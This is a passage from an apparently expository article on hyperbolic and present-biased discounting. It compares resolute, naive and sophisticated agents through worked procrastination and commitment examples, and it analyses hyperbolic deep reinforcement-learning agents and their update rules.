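The formal definitions differ in how the agent weights rewards and what it assumes about its later actions. A resolute agent discounts each reward by its time from the start, so after n steps it gives a reward t steps away the weight d(t + n). Naive and sophisticated agents discount by the delay from the present, so they give that reward the weight d(t). The naive agent assumes it will later take the actions that look best now, whereas the sophisticated agent assumes it will take the actions its policy will actually choose.

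### Clocks and ties

Skalse and Abate prove that the three types coincide under exponential discounting, because restarting the discounting at a later step doesn't change how the agent ranks its options. They also prove that all three types exist in every episodic problem, meaning one that must end within a fixed number of steps. This limit keeps returns finite, whereas a steady reward that never ended would have infinite value under hyperbolic discounting, because the weights 1, 1/2, 1/3, … have no finite sum.

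In an episodic problem, naive and sophisticated agents can always use a stationary policy, because their preferences depend only on what lies ahead. A resolute agent may need a policy that also depends on the time. In another of Skalse and Abate's examples, also with k = 1, the agent can take a reward of 2 immediately or 3 one step later. If it starts in that state, it compares 2 with 1.5 and takes the reward of 2. If it arrives there two steps after the start, it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits for the reward of 3. A policy that depends only on the state cannot make both choices.

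*Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) criticises the hyperbolic deep-learning agent of Fedus and colleagues for overlooking the need for time-dependent policies. The criticism is fair if the designer wants a resolute agent, but a naive or sophisticated agent does not need a time-dependent policy.

The problem for sophisticated agents is that several policies with different values can fit the definition. Suppose a hyperbolic agent with k = 1 can take 3 now, or move on to a choice between 5 at the next step and 10 at the step after that. When the second choice arrives, the agent will be indifferent, since 10/2 = 5. But at the start, the 5 is worth 2.50 and the 10 is worth 3.33, so the agent should move on if it will break the tie by waiting for the 10, and take the 3 if it will break the tie by taking the 5. Both policies are sophisticated, but an even mixture of them is not, because moving on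 would then be worth only 2.92 and the agent should always take the 3. Skalse and Abate prove that such cases exist, and they single out one policy by having the agent choose evenly between actions of equal value.

### A task that never gets done

In the gym example, the naive agent changes its mind once. In a longer task, it can do so at every step. Suppose a task costs 10 when the agent does it and pays 20 one step later, and the agent is present-biased with σ = 0.6 and γ = 1. Doing the task now is worth

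−10 + 0.6 × 20 = 2.

Planning to do it at the next step is worth

0.6 × (−10 + 20) = 6,

because the discount now shrinks the cost as well as the payment. The naive agent therefore waits. At the next step the numbers are the same, so it waits again, and without a deadline it never does the task. It always intends to act, but it ends up with 0 when it could have had 10. Jin and Yang (2026), in *General Optimal Stopping without Time Consistency*, give the example of a smoker whose best plan is always to quit tomorrow. A deadline would solve the naive agent's problem, since at the last step the choice is between 2 and nothing.

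Without a deadline, a sophisticated agent has no consistent policy for this task. If it expects to act at some later step, waiting is worth 6 and beats acting now. If it expects never to act, acting now is worth 2 and beats waiting. Either way, the agent's behaviour makes its prediction false. This does not contradict Skalse and Abate's theorem, because a task without a deadline is not episodic.

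The usual way to find a sophisticated policy is to start at the last step and work backwards. Jin and Yang point out that this is possible only with a finite number of steps. For infinitely many steps, they find no widely accepted definition of a sophisticated solution, so they propose their own. They call a stopping time "approachable" if, at every earlier moment, stopping at once is no better than stopping at some later moment up to that time. The solution is the latest approachable time. In the task above, every date qualifies, so by this definition the sophisticated agent never acts, just like the naive one. This is odd for an agent with perfect foresight, because at any step it would prefer acting to never acting.

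Delay carries no penalty in that task. Suppose instead that the payment falls by 3 with every step of delay, from 20 to 17, 14, 11 and so on. At step 1, acting immediately is worth 2, while waiting to act at step 2 is worth 0.6 × 7 = 4.2 and is the best plan available. The resolute agent follows that plan and gains 7. When step 2 comes, the naive agent values acting at 0.2 and waiting for step 3 at 2.4, so it waits. At step 3 it values acting at −1.6 and waiting at 0.6, so it waits again. By step 4 acting is worth −3.4, and after that the payment would be less than the cost of the task, so the agent gives up.

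The sophisticated agent predicts that it would not act at step 3 or later. At step 2 it therefore chooses between 0.2 and nothing, and it acts. This is the same action the resolute agent takes, although the sophisticated agent is not bound by its earlier plan.

### A report and a film coupon

Foresight does not always help. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, describe someone who goes to the cinema every Saturday. The next four films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to this person, in that order, and σ is 0.5 with γ = 1. In one version, the person must miss one film to write a report. In the other, the person has a coupon for only one film. The table shows when each type of agent writes the report or uses the coupon, with the value of the film missed or seen in brackets. O'Donoghue and Rabin do not consider a resolute agent, but its choices follow from the same numbers.

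| Agent | Writes the report | Uses the coupon |
|---|---|---|
| No present bias | Week 1 (misses 3) | Week 4 (sees 13) |
| Resolute | Week 2 (misses 5) | Week 4 (sees 13) |
| Naive | Week 4 (misses 13) | Week 3 (sees 8) |
| Sophisticated | Week 2 (misses 5) | Week 1 (sees 3) |

In the report example, the naive agent compares missing a film worth 3 now with missing one worth 5 next week, which it discounts to 2.5, so it waits. It waits again in week 2, when it compares 5 with 4, and in week 3, when it compares 8 with 6.5, so it has to miss the best film in week 4. The sophisticated agent predicts that in week 3 it would put the report off to week 4. In week 2 it therefore compares a loss of 5 now with a discounted loss of 6.5 in week 4, and writes the report.

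With the coupon, the same foresight makes the agent worse off. The sophisticated agent predicts that in week 3 it would take the 8, because waiting for the 13 would be worth only 6.5. In week 2 it would therefore compare 5 with 4 and take the 5. So in week 1 it compares 3 with 2.5 and sees the worst film. The naive agent does better because it wrongly believes that it will hold out for the 13, and so waits.

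O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that in one-off tasks of this type, a sophisticated agent never acts later than a naive agent with the same preferences, because waiting looks less attractive to an agent that does not trust its later choices. Freeman's *Revealing Sophistication and Naïveté from Procrastination* (2016) shows that an extra opportunity to do a task can make a naive agent finish later and a sophisticated one finish earlier, even if neither agent uses that opportunity.

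A sophisticated agent can even act too early. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, a paper is worth 12 if written on Friday and 18 if written on Saturday or Sunday. The sport the writer would miss is worth 3 on Friday, 8 on Saturday and 13 on Sunday. Without present bias, the writer would choose Saturday. The sophisticated writer predicts that on Saturday they would put the paper off until Sunday, so they write it on Friday.

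Judging whether an agent does "better" or acts "too early" requires a standard, and the agent's own preferences at different times conflict. O'Donoghue and Rabin judge outcomes from a long-run perspective, as if the agent had no present bias. By that standard, even a slight present bias can severely harm agents, but only naive ones when costs are immediate and only sophisticated ones when rewards are immediate.

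### A walk past the doughnut shop

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) apply the distinction to hyperbolic agents walking through a grid of streets to find somewhere to eat. Alice, who is naive, takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café but stops to eat at a doughnut shop on the way. Beth has similar preferences but is sophisticated, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. If there were no such route and she valued the café highly enough, she would walk past the shop, correctly believing that she could resist it. If she valued the café less, she would go straight to another, slightly closer doughnut shop.

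As a numerical example, suppose a doughnut worth 10 is five steps away, a café worth 16 is one step past it, and a detour reaches the café in eight steps. With k = 1, the discounted values at the start are 16/7, or 2.29, for the café by the short route, 1.78 for the café by the detour, and 1.67 for the doughnut. The naive agent takes the short route, but at the door of the doughnut shop the doughnut is worth 10 and the café only 8, so it goes in. The sophisticated agent predicts that it would do the same on the short route, so it takes the detour. If everything were two steps closer, the doughnut would be worth 2.50 and the detour 2.29, so the sophisticated agent would go straight to the doughnut.

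Evans and colleagues express both types of planning in a single recursion. Leaving aside some random noise in their agents' choices, the value of action a in state s at delay u is

Q(s, a, u) = r(s, a)/(1 + ku) + the expected value of Q(s′, a′, u + 1),

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that the agent expects to take there. When it actually chooses an action, the agent sets u to 0. The two types differ only in how they predict a′. The naive agent predicts the action that it would choose at delay u + 1, as though the next state were still in the future when it got there. The sophisticated agent predicts the action that it would choose at delay 0, which is how it will in fact choose. A resolute agent would use the naive agent's prediction but set u to the number of steps since the start whenever it acts. A small change in the code is therefore enough to turn one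 type into another, without any change to the rewards or to k.

### Tasks as graphs

Kleinberg and Oren (2014), in *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, ask how much a naive agent can lose in any task. They represent a task as a graph in which points are stages of the work, one-way links are actions with costs, and no route returns to an earlier stage. The agent must get from the start to the goal. At each point, it finds the route that minimises the cost of the first link plus σ times the cost of the rest, follows that first link, and then chooses again.

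In one of their graphs, with σ = 0.5, the agent has three routes. The links of the first cost 16, 2 and 2, and those of the second cost 8, 8 and 8. The third shares its first link with the second and costs 8, 2 and 16. At the start, the routes appear to cost 18, 16 and 17, so the naive agent sets out on the second. After the first link, the rest of the second route appears to cost 12 and the rest of the third 10, so the agent switches to the third. Its total cost is 26, compared with 24 for the second route and 20 for the first. A sophisticated agent would foresee the switch but still take the third route, because at the start that route's apparent cost of 17 is lower than the first route's 18.

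The losses can be much larger. Suppose a task costs 1 on day 0, 1.5 on day 1, 2.25 on day 2 and so on until a deadline on day 10, with no separate penalty for waiting. With σ = 0.6, doing it tomorrow always appears to cost 0.9 times as much as doing it today. A naive agent therefore waits until day 10, when the cost is 1.5^10, or about 58. With a deadline on day 20, the cost would be more than 3,300.

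Kleinberg and Oren call the graph of such a task a fan, which is a chain of points that each have their own link to the goal. They prove that if a naive agent's cost, relative to the lowest-cost route, grows exponentially with the size of the graph, then the graph must contain a large fan, possibly after some neighbouring points are merged. A single move can multiply the lowest remaining cost by at most 1/σ, because otherwise the agent would have preferred the lowest-cost route from where it stood. A very high total cost therefore requires many bad moves, and each point where one begins has a separate route to the goal. *Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning* (2014) gives the exact bound. If the graph contains no fan with a chain of k points, the naive agent's cost is at most (1/σ)^(k−2) times the lowest possible cost, or 4.6 times when σ = 0.6 and k = 5.

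Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016) prove in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* that a sophisticated agent's total cost is at most 1/σ times the lowest possible cost, however long the task. The proof works back from the goal. It defines a route's apparent cost by counting the next link at 1/σ times its cost and later links at face value, which leaves the agent's ranking of routes unchanged. If the limit holds from every later point, then taking the first link of the cheapest route and continuing in its own way would appear to cost the agent at most 1/σ times the cheapest route. The link the agent actually chooses appears to cost no more than that, and the true cost is never higher than the apparent cost, so the limit also holds from the current point.

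In the task with rising costs, the sophisticated agent incurs a cost of only 1. It predicts that on day 1 it would put the task off until day 2, and the discounted cost of that delay, 0.6 × 2.25 = 1.35, is more than 1, so it acts on day 0. The guarantee depends on the agent knowing its own bias. Kleinberg and colleagues show that an agent that underestimates its bias can have exponentially large losses, as a fully naive agent can. If it overestimates its bias, its losses are still bounded, and the bound depends on the bias it believes it has.

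When the agent collects rewards instead of incurring costs, the order reverses and the naive agent does better. Suppose the agent may take only one reward, which grows from 1 on day 0 to 1.5, 2.25 and so on, up to 58 on day 10. The naive agent waits until day 9 and takes 38. The sophisticated agent predicts that it would give in on every later day, so it takes 1 on day 0, as with the film coupon. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a naive agent always collects at least a share σ of the largest possible total, while a sophisticated agent's share can be exponentially small.

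### Paying to be bound

A commitment device removes a later option or attaches a penalty to it. An agent has a reason to give up some reward for such a device if it expects to depart from the plan it now thinks best. The most it would give up is the difference, under its present discount weights, between the value of that plan and the value of what it expects to do without the device. This difference is zero for a resolute agent, which keeps to its plan. A naive agent wrongly expects to keep to its plan too, so, as O'Donoghue and Rabin point out, only a sophisticated agent wants to bind itself.

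A sophisticated agent does not always benefit from committing itself in advance. In the gym example, it would give up as much as 1 unit of value at the start for a contract that forced it to exercise. With the film coupon, it would give up as much as 3.5 to commit itself to the last film, since that plan is worth 6.5 in week 1 and the film it would otherwise see is worth 3. In the report example, it would give up nothing, because it already expects to follow the plan it prefers and write the report in week 2.

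How much reward an agent would give up to bind itself also depends on when it can do so. In the choice between 10 and 16, a hyperbolic agent with k = 1 would give up at most 0.33 one step before the 10 becomes available, 0.70 three steps before and 0.42 ten steps before. The amount is small at one step because the agent only slightly prefers the 16, and it is smaller at ten steps than at three because both rewards are then worth little compared with an immediate one. A present-biased agent with σ = 0.6 and γ = 0.95 would give up the most, 2.96, one step before. Once the 10 is available, neither agent would give up anything to remove that option.

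An agent may not need an explicit forecast of its own behaviour to bind itself. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2012), in *Don't Let Me Do That!*, review their simulations of four learning models choosing between two branches. One branch led to a later choice between a small, early reward and a large, late one, and the other offered only the large reward. Only one model learned to take the restricted branch. It combines many exponential learners with different discount factors, and the average of their discount curves is close to a hyperbola over several steps. The other three models discounted hyperbolically only in special cases, such as across a single step. *Discounting of reward sequences* disputes part of this result, mentioning unpublished simulations in which one of those three also bound itself after a minor adjustment.

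In the successful model, reinforcement alone can produce commitment, so commitment does not prove that an agent represents its future choices. Kurth-Nelson and Redish also found that commitment is sensitive to the exact shape of the discount curve. They compared two people whose answers gave nearly the same hyperbolic k, and predicted from the full curves that only one of them would commit.

People may also commit in advance for reasons other than a fear of giving in. In an experiment in *Conquering the inner couch potato*, participants could commit to a larger reward that required waiting. A simpler model without failures of willpower explained their uncommitted choices better than a model that included them.

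A naive agent will not choose to commit itself in advance, so someone else has to impose the commitment. Kleinberg and Oren describe a student with σ = 0.5 who must complete two projects in a three-week course. A week takes 1 unit of effort with no project, 4 with one and 9 with both, and passing is worth 16, or 8 after discounting. The student plans to do one project in week 2 and the other in week 3. In week 2, that plan seems to take 4 + 2 = 6 units, while leaving both projects to week 3 seems to take 1 + 4.5 = 5.5, so the student does nothing. In week 3, doing both projects takes 9 units, which is more than the discounted reward of 8, and the student drops out. If the teacher requires the first project by the end of week 2, the student finishes the course.

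Such interventions are generally hard to choose well. *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (Belova, Dementiev and colleagues, 2026) studies a supervisor who adds or deletes links in a graph so that a naive agent completes certain essential steps. In its example, an engineer takes a shortcut that skips an evaluation. If the supervisor only deletes the shortcut, the engineer takes another route that skips the evaluation, so the supervisor must also add a link that brings it back into the engineer's path. Finding the smallest set of changes is NP-hard even for graphs with a simple, almost tree-like structure, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

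## Learning hyperbolic values from experience

A planner that knows its environment can work out the resolute, naive or sophisticated choice directly. Most reinforcement-learning agents have no such model and estimate Q-values by trial and error. The rule that updates these Q-values implies a forecast of the agent's later actions, even though the agent makes no explicit one. The published description of the hyperbolic deep-learning agent by Fedus and colleagues fits two different update rules, which lead to different choices in the gym example. The agent buys the membership and wastes it under one rule, and never buys it under the other.

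### Why the usual update fails

Q-learning, a standard method, corrects a Q-value after every step. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives the reward r and arrives in state s′. It then moves its estimate of Q(s, a) a little way towards

r + γ × (the highest Q-value in s′).

The agent uses one estimate to improve another, a method called bootstrapping. This works only because exponential discounting shrinks the weight on a reward by the same factor for each additional step of delay.

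Hyperbolic weights shrink by a different factor at each delay. With k = 1, the weights seen from s are those seen from s′ multiplied by 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, so the agent would need to know when each reward arrives to convert between them. The value of s′ is a single number and does not contain that information.

For example, suppose one action leads to a state that gives a reward of 6 immediately, and another leads to a state that gives a reward of 12 after one more step. Both states have a hyperbolic value of 6. But one step earlier, the reward of 6 is worth 3 and the reward of 12 is worth 4, so the second action is better. An update that uses only the value of the next state would treat the two actions as equal.

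### A hyperbola made of exponentials

The recursion does work for each exponential discount function separately, and a hyperbola is an average of exponentials:

∫₀¹ γ^(kt) dγ = 1/(1 + kt).

With k = 1, averaging γ^t over all discount factors between 0 and 1 gives weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 for the first four steps. In the example above, a learner with discount factor γ values the two actions at 6γ and 12γ². The averages of these values over γ are 3 and 4, the correct hyperbolic values.

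The same averaging works for whole Q-values, because a return is just a sum of weighted rewards. For any fixed policy, and as long as the sums are finite, the hyperbolic Q-value is the average of the exponential ones:

Q_hyperbolic(s, a) = ∫₀¹ Q_(γ^k)(s, a) dγ,

where the subscript on the right is the discount factor. Fedus and colleagues also give an equivalent version in which each Q_γ has the weight w(γ) = (1/k)γ^(1/k − 1). These weights are the prior over hazard rates from Sozou's argument, rewritten with γ = e^(−λ), and other priors produce other discount functions. If the hazard rate is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and k, for instance, the result is (1 − e^(−kt))/(kt).

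Kurth-Nelson and Redish had already built a model on this principle in *Temporal-difference reinforcement learning with distributed representations* (2009). Their model contains many small learners, each with its own discount factor, which vote on the next action. According to Fedus and colleagues, the votes approximated hyperbolic discounting well in simulations of a standard animal experiment that adjusts the delay to a reward. Fedus and colleagues' own agent takes a weighted average of the Q-values instead of sampling among learners, as the earlier model did, and a single neural network computes all the Q-values from a shared internal representation of the state.

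No agent can learn infinitely many Q-values, so a finite sum has to replace the integral. The agent picks points x₀, x₁, … between 0 and 1, learns one Q-value with discount factor γᵢ = xᵢ^k for each, and adds them up:

Q_hyperbolic(s, a) ≈ Σ (xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ) Q_γᵢ(s, a).

The points follow the formula xᵢ = 1 − bⁱ, which crowds them towards the patient end. The designer sets b through the largest discount factor the agent should have to learn, since learning becomes unstable as γ approaches 1. This cap changes the discount function. Cutting the integral off at a largest factor γ_max leaves, after rescaling,

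d(t) = γ_max^t / (1 + kt).

The curve starts out hyperbolic but eventually falls exponentially.

### One choice in Pathworld

Fedus and colleagues first tested the approximation in a simple environment called Pathworld. The agent chooses one of several paths and follows it to the end. Path i is i² steps long and gives a reward of i, so longer paths give larger rewards but expose the agent to any hazard for longer. During training there was no hazard, and the agent maximised hyperbolically discounted reward. During evaluation, the environment drew a hidden hazard rate for each episode, with a mean of 0.05 per step, and rewards counted in full if the agent survived to collect them.

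The hyperbolic agent with k = 0.05 estimated the value of the paths with a mean squared error of 0.002. The best agent with a single discount factor had an error of 0.566, and the others had errors between 1.461 and 2.809. This confirms that a finite set of exponential learners can closely approximate a hyperbola. Lowering the largest discount factor in the set from 0.999 to 0.99 raised the error to 0.233, so the largest factor must be very close to 1.

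A large error in value does not always cause a bad choice. By the hazard formula, path i is worth i/(1 + 0.05i²), so paths 4 and 5 tie for best at 2.22. An exponential agent with γ = 0.975 picks path 4, and Fedus and colleagues acknowledge that this agent chooses correctly. With γ = 0.99 it would pick path 7, worth 2.03, and with γ = 0.95 it would pick path 3, worth 2.07. Either choice loses less than a tenth of the attainable reward.

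The advantage also depends on having the right prior. When the agent assumed a mean hazard of 0.1 and the true mean was 0.05, its error rose to 0.493. When the true hazard came from a uniform distribution with the same mean, the hyperbolic agent's error was 0.235, only slightly lower than the exponential agent's error of 0.266 with γ = 0.975.

Pathworld cannot reveal a preference reversal, because the agent chooses its path once, at the start of each episode, and cannot change it later.

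### Atari scores and the extra predictions

The second test used Atari video games, where an agent makes thousands of decisions. Fedus and colleagues added their method to Rainbow, an agent that combines several improvements to deep Q-learning. The hyperbolic version, Hyper-Rainbow, scored higher than Rainbow on 14 of 19 randomly chosen games, with three training runs per game.

Hyper-Rainbow differs from Rainbow in that it learns Q-values for many discount factors and acts on their hyperbolic average. To separate the effects of these two changes, the researchers trained a third agent, Multi-Rainbow, which learns the same set of Q-values but acts on only one of them, with a fixed discount factor. Multi-Rainbow did nearly as well as Hyper-Rainbow, and the difference was not significant. Hyper-Rainbow's gain over Rainbow therefore came from the additional predictions, not from acting hyperbolically.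 Predicting rewards over several horizons is what researchers call an auxiliary task, and it probably makes the network form a more useful representation of the game.

The auxiliary task doesn't help in every game. Multi-Rainbow's final score was higher than Rainbow's in 39 of 60 games, lower in 18 and tied in 3. In *Seaquest* the task raised the score from about 11,800 to 65,000, but in *Private Eye* the score fell from about 21,600 to 900. The extra predictions also worked poorly with the Rainbow component that replays surprising experiences more often.

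There was little reason to expect that acting on hyperbolic values would help in these games. Fedus and colleagues expect a benefit only if the hazard rate is uncertain and the agent faces real trade-offs between small, near rewards and large, distant ones. Atari games are stable and repetitive, and the main source of randomness in these experiments was that the game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action.

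The agent's discounting also may not have been very hyperbolic. The settings listed for Multi-Rainbow are ten discount factors, a largest factor of 0.99 and k = 0.01. If Hyper-Rainbow used the same settings, even an exact integral would give a reward 100 steps away a weight of 0.99^100/2, or about 0.18. A true hyperbola with this k would give it 0.50, and an ordinary exponential agent with γ = 0.99 would give it 0.37, so the "hyperbolic" agent would give distant rewards less weight than the exponential one.

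### The next action in the update

The integral gives a correct hyperbolic Q-value only if all the exponential Q-values describe the same policy, and learning can easily break this condition. In ordinary Q-learning, each update assumes that the agent will next take the action with the highest Q-value. With many discount factors, there are two ways to choose that action. Under a separate rule, the learner for each discount factor uses the action that is best by its own Q-values. Under a shared rule, the agent combines the Q-values in the next state to find the action it would take there, and every learner's update uses that action.

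Fedus and colleagues did not run the gym example, but we can use their integral to work out what would happen in it under each rule. Buying the membership yields −1, exercising at the next step yields −16, and the benefit one step later is 30. With k = 1, the integral weights all discount factors between 0 and 1 equally.

Once the agent has the membership, the learner with discount factor γ values exercising at −16 + 30γ and going home at 0. The average value of exercising is −16 + 15 = −1, so the agent goes home under either rule.

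The rules differ at the start. Under the separate rule, every learner with γ above 8/15 assumes that the agent will exercise, and every learner with a lower γ assumes that it will go home. The average value of buying is then

−1 + ∫ γ(30γ − 16) dγ, taken from γ = 8/15 to γ = 1,

which is about 1.76. The agent buys the membership, finds at the next step that exercising is worth −1, and goes home, just like the naive agent. Under the shared rule, all the learners assume that it will go home, so buying is worth −1 and the agent stays away, just like the sophisticated agent.

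The separate rule gives more optimistic values than true naivety. A naive agent values buying at 1, the value of the best complete plan. The separate rule gives 1.76, more than any single plan is worth, because it combines learners that would exercise with learners that would not, as if the agent could do both. If the membership cost 2.50 instead of 1, the full plan would be worth −0.50 and a naive agent would go home immediately. The separate-rule agent would still value buying at 0.26 and buy.

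The rules also lead to different behaviour when the agent can restrict its later choices. Suppose a hyperbolic agent with k = 1 is one step away from a choice between 10 at once and 16 a step later, and it can remove the 10 in advance without penalty. Removing the 10 leaves only the 16, which is now worth 16/3, or 5.33. Under the shared rule, keeping the choice open is worth only 5, because the agent would take the 10, so it removes that option. Under the separate rule, keeping the choice open appears to be worth 5.98, because the impatient learners' values are based on taking the 10 and the patient learners' values on taking the 16. With accurate Q-values, a separate-rule agent never gains by removing an option, since each learner's values are calculated as if the agent will take whichever option that learner ranks highest. Kurth-Nelson and Redish found that a model with many exponential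 learners did learn to take a restricted branch, which suggests that its learners' values reflected the choices the model actually made.

The shared rule has its own weakness in tasks without a deadline, where there may be no consistent policy to learn, as in the procrastination task discussed earlier. With k = 1, this happens if doing a task gives a reward of −10 immediately and 21 one step later. The updates push the agent towards waiting if it would act at the next step, and towards acting if it would always wait, so the learned policy may never settle.

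Fedus and colleagues do not make clear which rule their agent used. They define the Q-values for one common policy, as their proof requires, which suggests the shared rule. But they also write that the agent learns each Q-value by standard Q-learning, which would normally mean the separate rule. Checking how the training code computes the target of each update would settle the question. Until someone does, it would be wrong to describe the agent simply as naive or as sophisticated.

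### Weights that follow the clock

In *Decoupling Time and Risk*, Moghimi, Coache and Ku raise a different objection. The Fedus agent combines its Q-values with the same weights at every step, so it restarts the hyperbolic discount curve each time it acts. Its policy is therefore not guaranteed to maximize any single objective, such as the discounted return from the start of the episode. They credit this criticism to *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022), in which Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl also worked out a time-dependent solution in continuous time.

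The hazard argument that motivated the agent does not justify restarting the hyperbola within an episode, so the objection is strong by that standard. The objection is weaker if the designer does not want a resolute agent.

For a resolute agent, the value recursion can be repaired by making it depend on the step number t:

Q_t(s, a) = r + [d(t + 1)/d(t)] × (the highest Q_(t+1) in s′).

With k = 1, the factor in square brackets is 1/2 at the start, 2/3 one step later and 10/11 at t = 9. In the gym example, exercising at the second step is worth −16 + (2/3) × 30 = 4, and buying at the start is worth −1 + 4/2 = 1, so the agent buys the membership and uses it.

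Moghimi and colleagues apply the same idea to an agent with many discount factors. Each learner still discounts exponentially, but at step t the agent multiplies each learner's original weight by γᵢ^t and rescales the weights to sum to 1. As an episode goes on, weight shifts from the impatient learners to the patient ones. This is equivalent to the Bayesian update in the earlier hazard example. Since γ = e^(−λ), multiplying by γ^t multiplies the prior by the chance of surviving t steps at hazard rate λ. All the learners update towards the same next action, so the algorithm uses the shared rule.

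The table shows the gym values for all three designs, first for the exact integral and then for a sum of ten learners. The learners' largest discount factor is 0.99, and the sum is rescaled so that an immediate reward has a weight of 1.

| Design | Buying, exact | Exercising, exact | Buying, ten learners | Exercising, ten learners | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rule, fixed weights | 1.76 | −1 | 1.11 | −4.58 | Buys, then goes home |
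| Shared rule, fixed weights | −1 | −1 | −1 | −4.58 | Goes home at once |
| Shared rule, clock-based weights | 1 | 4 | 0.69 | 4.43 | Buys and exercises |

The ten-learner sum gives noticeably different values, but none of the choices changes. All three designs use the same rewards, k and discount factors.

### Whether a stationary policy can reverse

A stationary policy can produce a preference reversal. In the gym example, the separate-rule agent buys a membership whenever it is at the entrance without one and goes home whenever it has one. This policy is stationary because it depends only on the state. The purchase makes sense only as part of a plan to exercise, yet the agent abandons that plan one step later without learning anything new. This contradicts the claim in *Decoupling Time and Risk* that hyperbolic discounting produces preference reversals "which a stationary policy cannot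 capture".

The claim seems to rest on a different meaning of "reversal". Moghimi and colleagues adapt the stranger's offer from Fedus and colleagues into a choice between $1 at time t and $1.10 at time t + 1. For some values of k, a hyperbolic agent prefers the $1 when t is 0 and the $1.10 when t is 365. If the agent faces this choice in the same state at both times, a stationary policy must make the same choice both times, so choosing differently requires a policy that depends on time. But the two choices involve different pairs of dated rewards, and an agent can prefer the earlier reward in one pair and the later reward in the other without changing its mind. People show this pattern in answers given on a single day.

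Suppose an agent with k = 1 faces a choice between 10 now and 16 a step later, in the same state, at step 0 and again at step 1. An agent with clock-based weights takes the 10 the first time and waits for the 16 the second time. Its behaviour changes, but it had planned this at step 0, so its preference has not reversed. An agent with fixed weights takes the 10 both times. This is a preference reversal, because at step 0 it preferred to wait at the second choice.

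Moghimi's own summary of *Decoupling Time and Risk* supports this reading. Moghimi explains that fixed weights reset the agent's "time zero" at every step, so a step later the agent prefers a different policy from the one it planned at the start. Moghimi attributes this preference reversal to the stationary agent.

The main limitation of a stationary policy is that it cannot always carry out a resolute plan. Whether a stationary agent shows preference reversals depends on the update rule.

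### Scores on fifty games

Moghimi and colleagues compared clock-based and fixed weights on 50 Atari games, with three training runs per game and 10 million steps per run. Both agents used ten discount factors and k = 0.05. The agent with clock-based weights scored higher on 39 games, with a mean improvement of 39.89 per cent and a median of 18.14 per cent. A few games with very large percentage gains raised the mean.

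Part of this gain came from giving the agent with clock-based weights the step number as an input, which can help in a game regardless of the discounting. A second comparison tested the weights more fairly by giving the step number to the fixed-weight agent as well. The agent with clock-based weights still scored higher on 33 of 50 games, but the improvement was much smaller, with a mean of 15.73 per cent and a median of 8.02 per cent.

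| Agent compared with the clock-based one | Has the step number | Games on which the clock-based agent scored higher | Median improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, fixed weights | No | 39 of 50 | 18.14% |
| Hyperbolic, fixed weights | Yes | 33 of 50 | 8.02% |
| Many discount factors, acts on the largest | No | 36 of 50 | 17.0% |
| Single discount factor, γ = 0.99 | No | 40 of 50 | 51.3% |

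Even the fairer comparison may not measure time consistency alone, because the ten-learner sum poorly approximates the hyperbola over short delays. In Moghimi and colleagues' formulas, the first point is x₀ = 0, so the first learner has a discount factor of 0 and counts only the immediate reward. With k = 0.05 and a largest factor of 0.999, this learner gets about a third of the total weight. The sum then gives rewards at delays of 0, 1 and 2 steps relative weights of 1, 0.65 and 0.63, while the true hyperbola gives 1, 0.95 and 0.91.

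With fixed weights, the agent therefore has a much stronger present bias at every step than its k implies. With clock-based weights, the learner with γ = 0 stops contributing after the first step because its weight is multiplied by 0. Some of the improvement may come from removing this artefact of the approximation. That cannot easily explain all of the improvement, because the clock-based agent also beat the agent that acted on its largest discount factor, which has no such bias. However, that agent had no access to the step number, so this comparison has the same flaw as the first. Repeating the experiment with more learners, and giving every agent the step number, would show how much of the gain comes from consistency.

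The scores show that clock-based weights helped in these games under these settings, but they don't measure how often the other agent reversed its preferences. An agent can score badly without any reversals, and frequent reversals may lose it few points. To detect reversals, the researchers would have had to record which later action an agent's values favoured at one step and compare it with the action the agent took when the time came.

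Other work on hyperbolic deep-learning agents also measures performance. A dissertation, *Non-exponential reward discounting in deep reinforcement learning*, examines how quickly such agents learn, how well they generalise to new tasks and whether hyperbolic discounting helps groups of agents to cooperate.

### Choosing the earlier goal

Moghimi and colleagues report preference reversals in a simulated investment problem. The agent starts with a wealth of 100 and chooses among 15 portfolios in each period. It can spend 100 on a first goal halfway through and 150 on a second at the end. In the most revealing version, which lasts 30 periods, the first goal is worth 1,000 and the second 2,000. Paying for the first usually leaves too little for the second.

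The hyperbolic agent, with k = 0.05, bought the first goal in 43.8 per cent of simulations and the second in 58.7 per cent. An exponential agent with γ = 0.99 bought the first in 27.5 per cent and the second in 69.8 per cent. The difference was much smaller in a 10-period version, where agents bought the first goal in 28.3 per cent of simulations with hyperbolic discounting and 25.7 per cent with exponential discounting.

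The shift towards the earlier goal shows impatience. Moghimi and colleagues also interpret it as preference reversal, but a reversal requires one agent to change its ranking of the same two goals as time passes, and this experiment compares the choices of two agents. The hyperbolic agent uses clock-based discounting, so if its values are accurate, it keeps its original ranking throughout.

An exponential agent with γ = 0.9765 would rank every investment strategy in the same order as the hyperbolic agent with k = 0.05. Only periods 15 and 30 matter in this problem, and both agents weight a reward at period 30 at 70 per cent of an equal reward at period 15. The more patient exponential agent, with γ = 0.99, weights it at 86 per cent, which is why it waits more often.

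## Learning with present-biased discounting

A hyperbolic learner combines Q-values for many discount factors. A present-biased learner needs only two, because its discount function is a weighted average of two exponentials, one with discount factor 0 and weight 1 − σ, and one with discount factor γ and weight σ. Together they give an immediate reward a weight of 1 and a reward t ≥ 1 steps away a weight of σγ^t. The Q-value for discount factor 0 includes only the immediate reward, so only one ordinary exponential learner is needed to predict later rewards.

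### One rule for the first step, another for the rest

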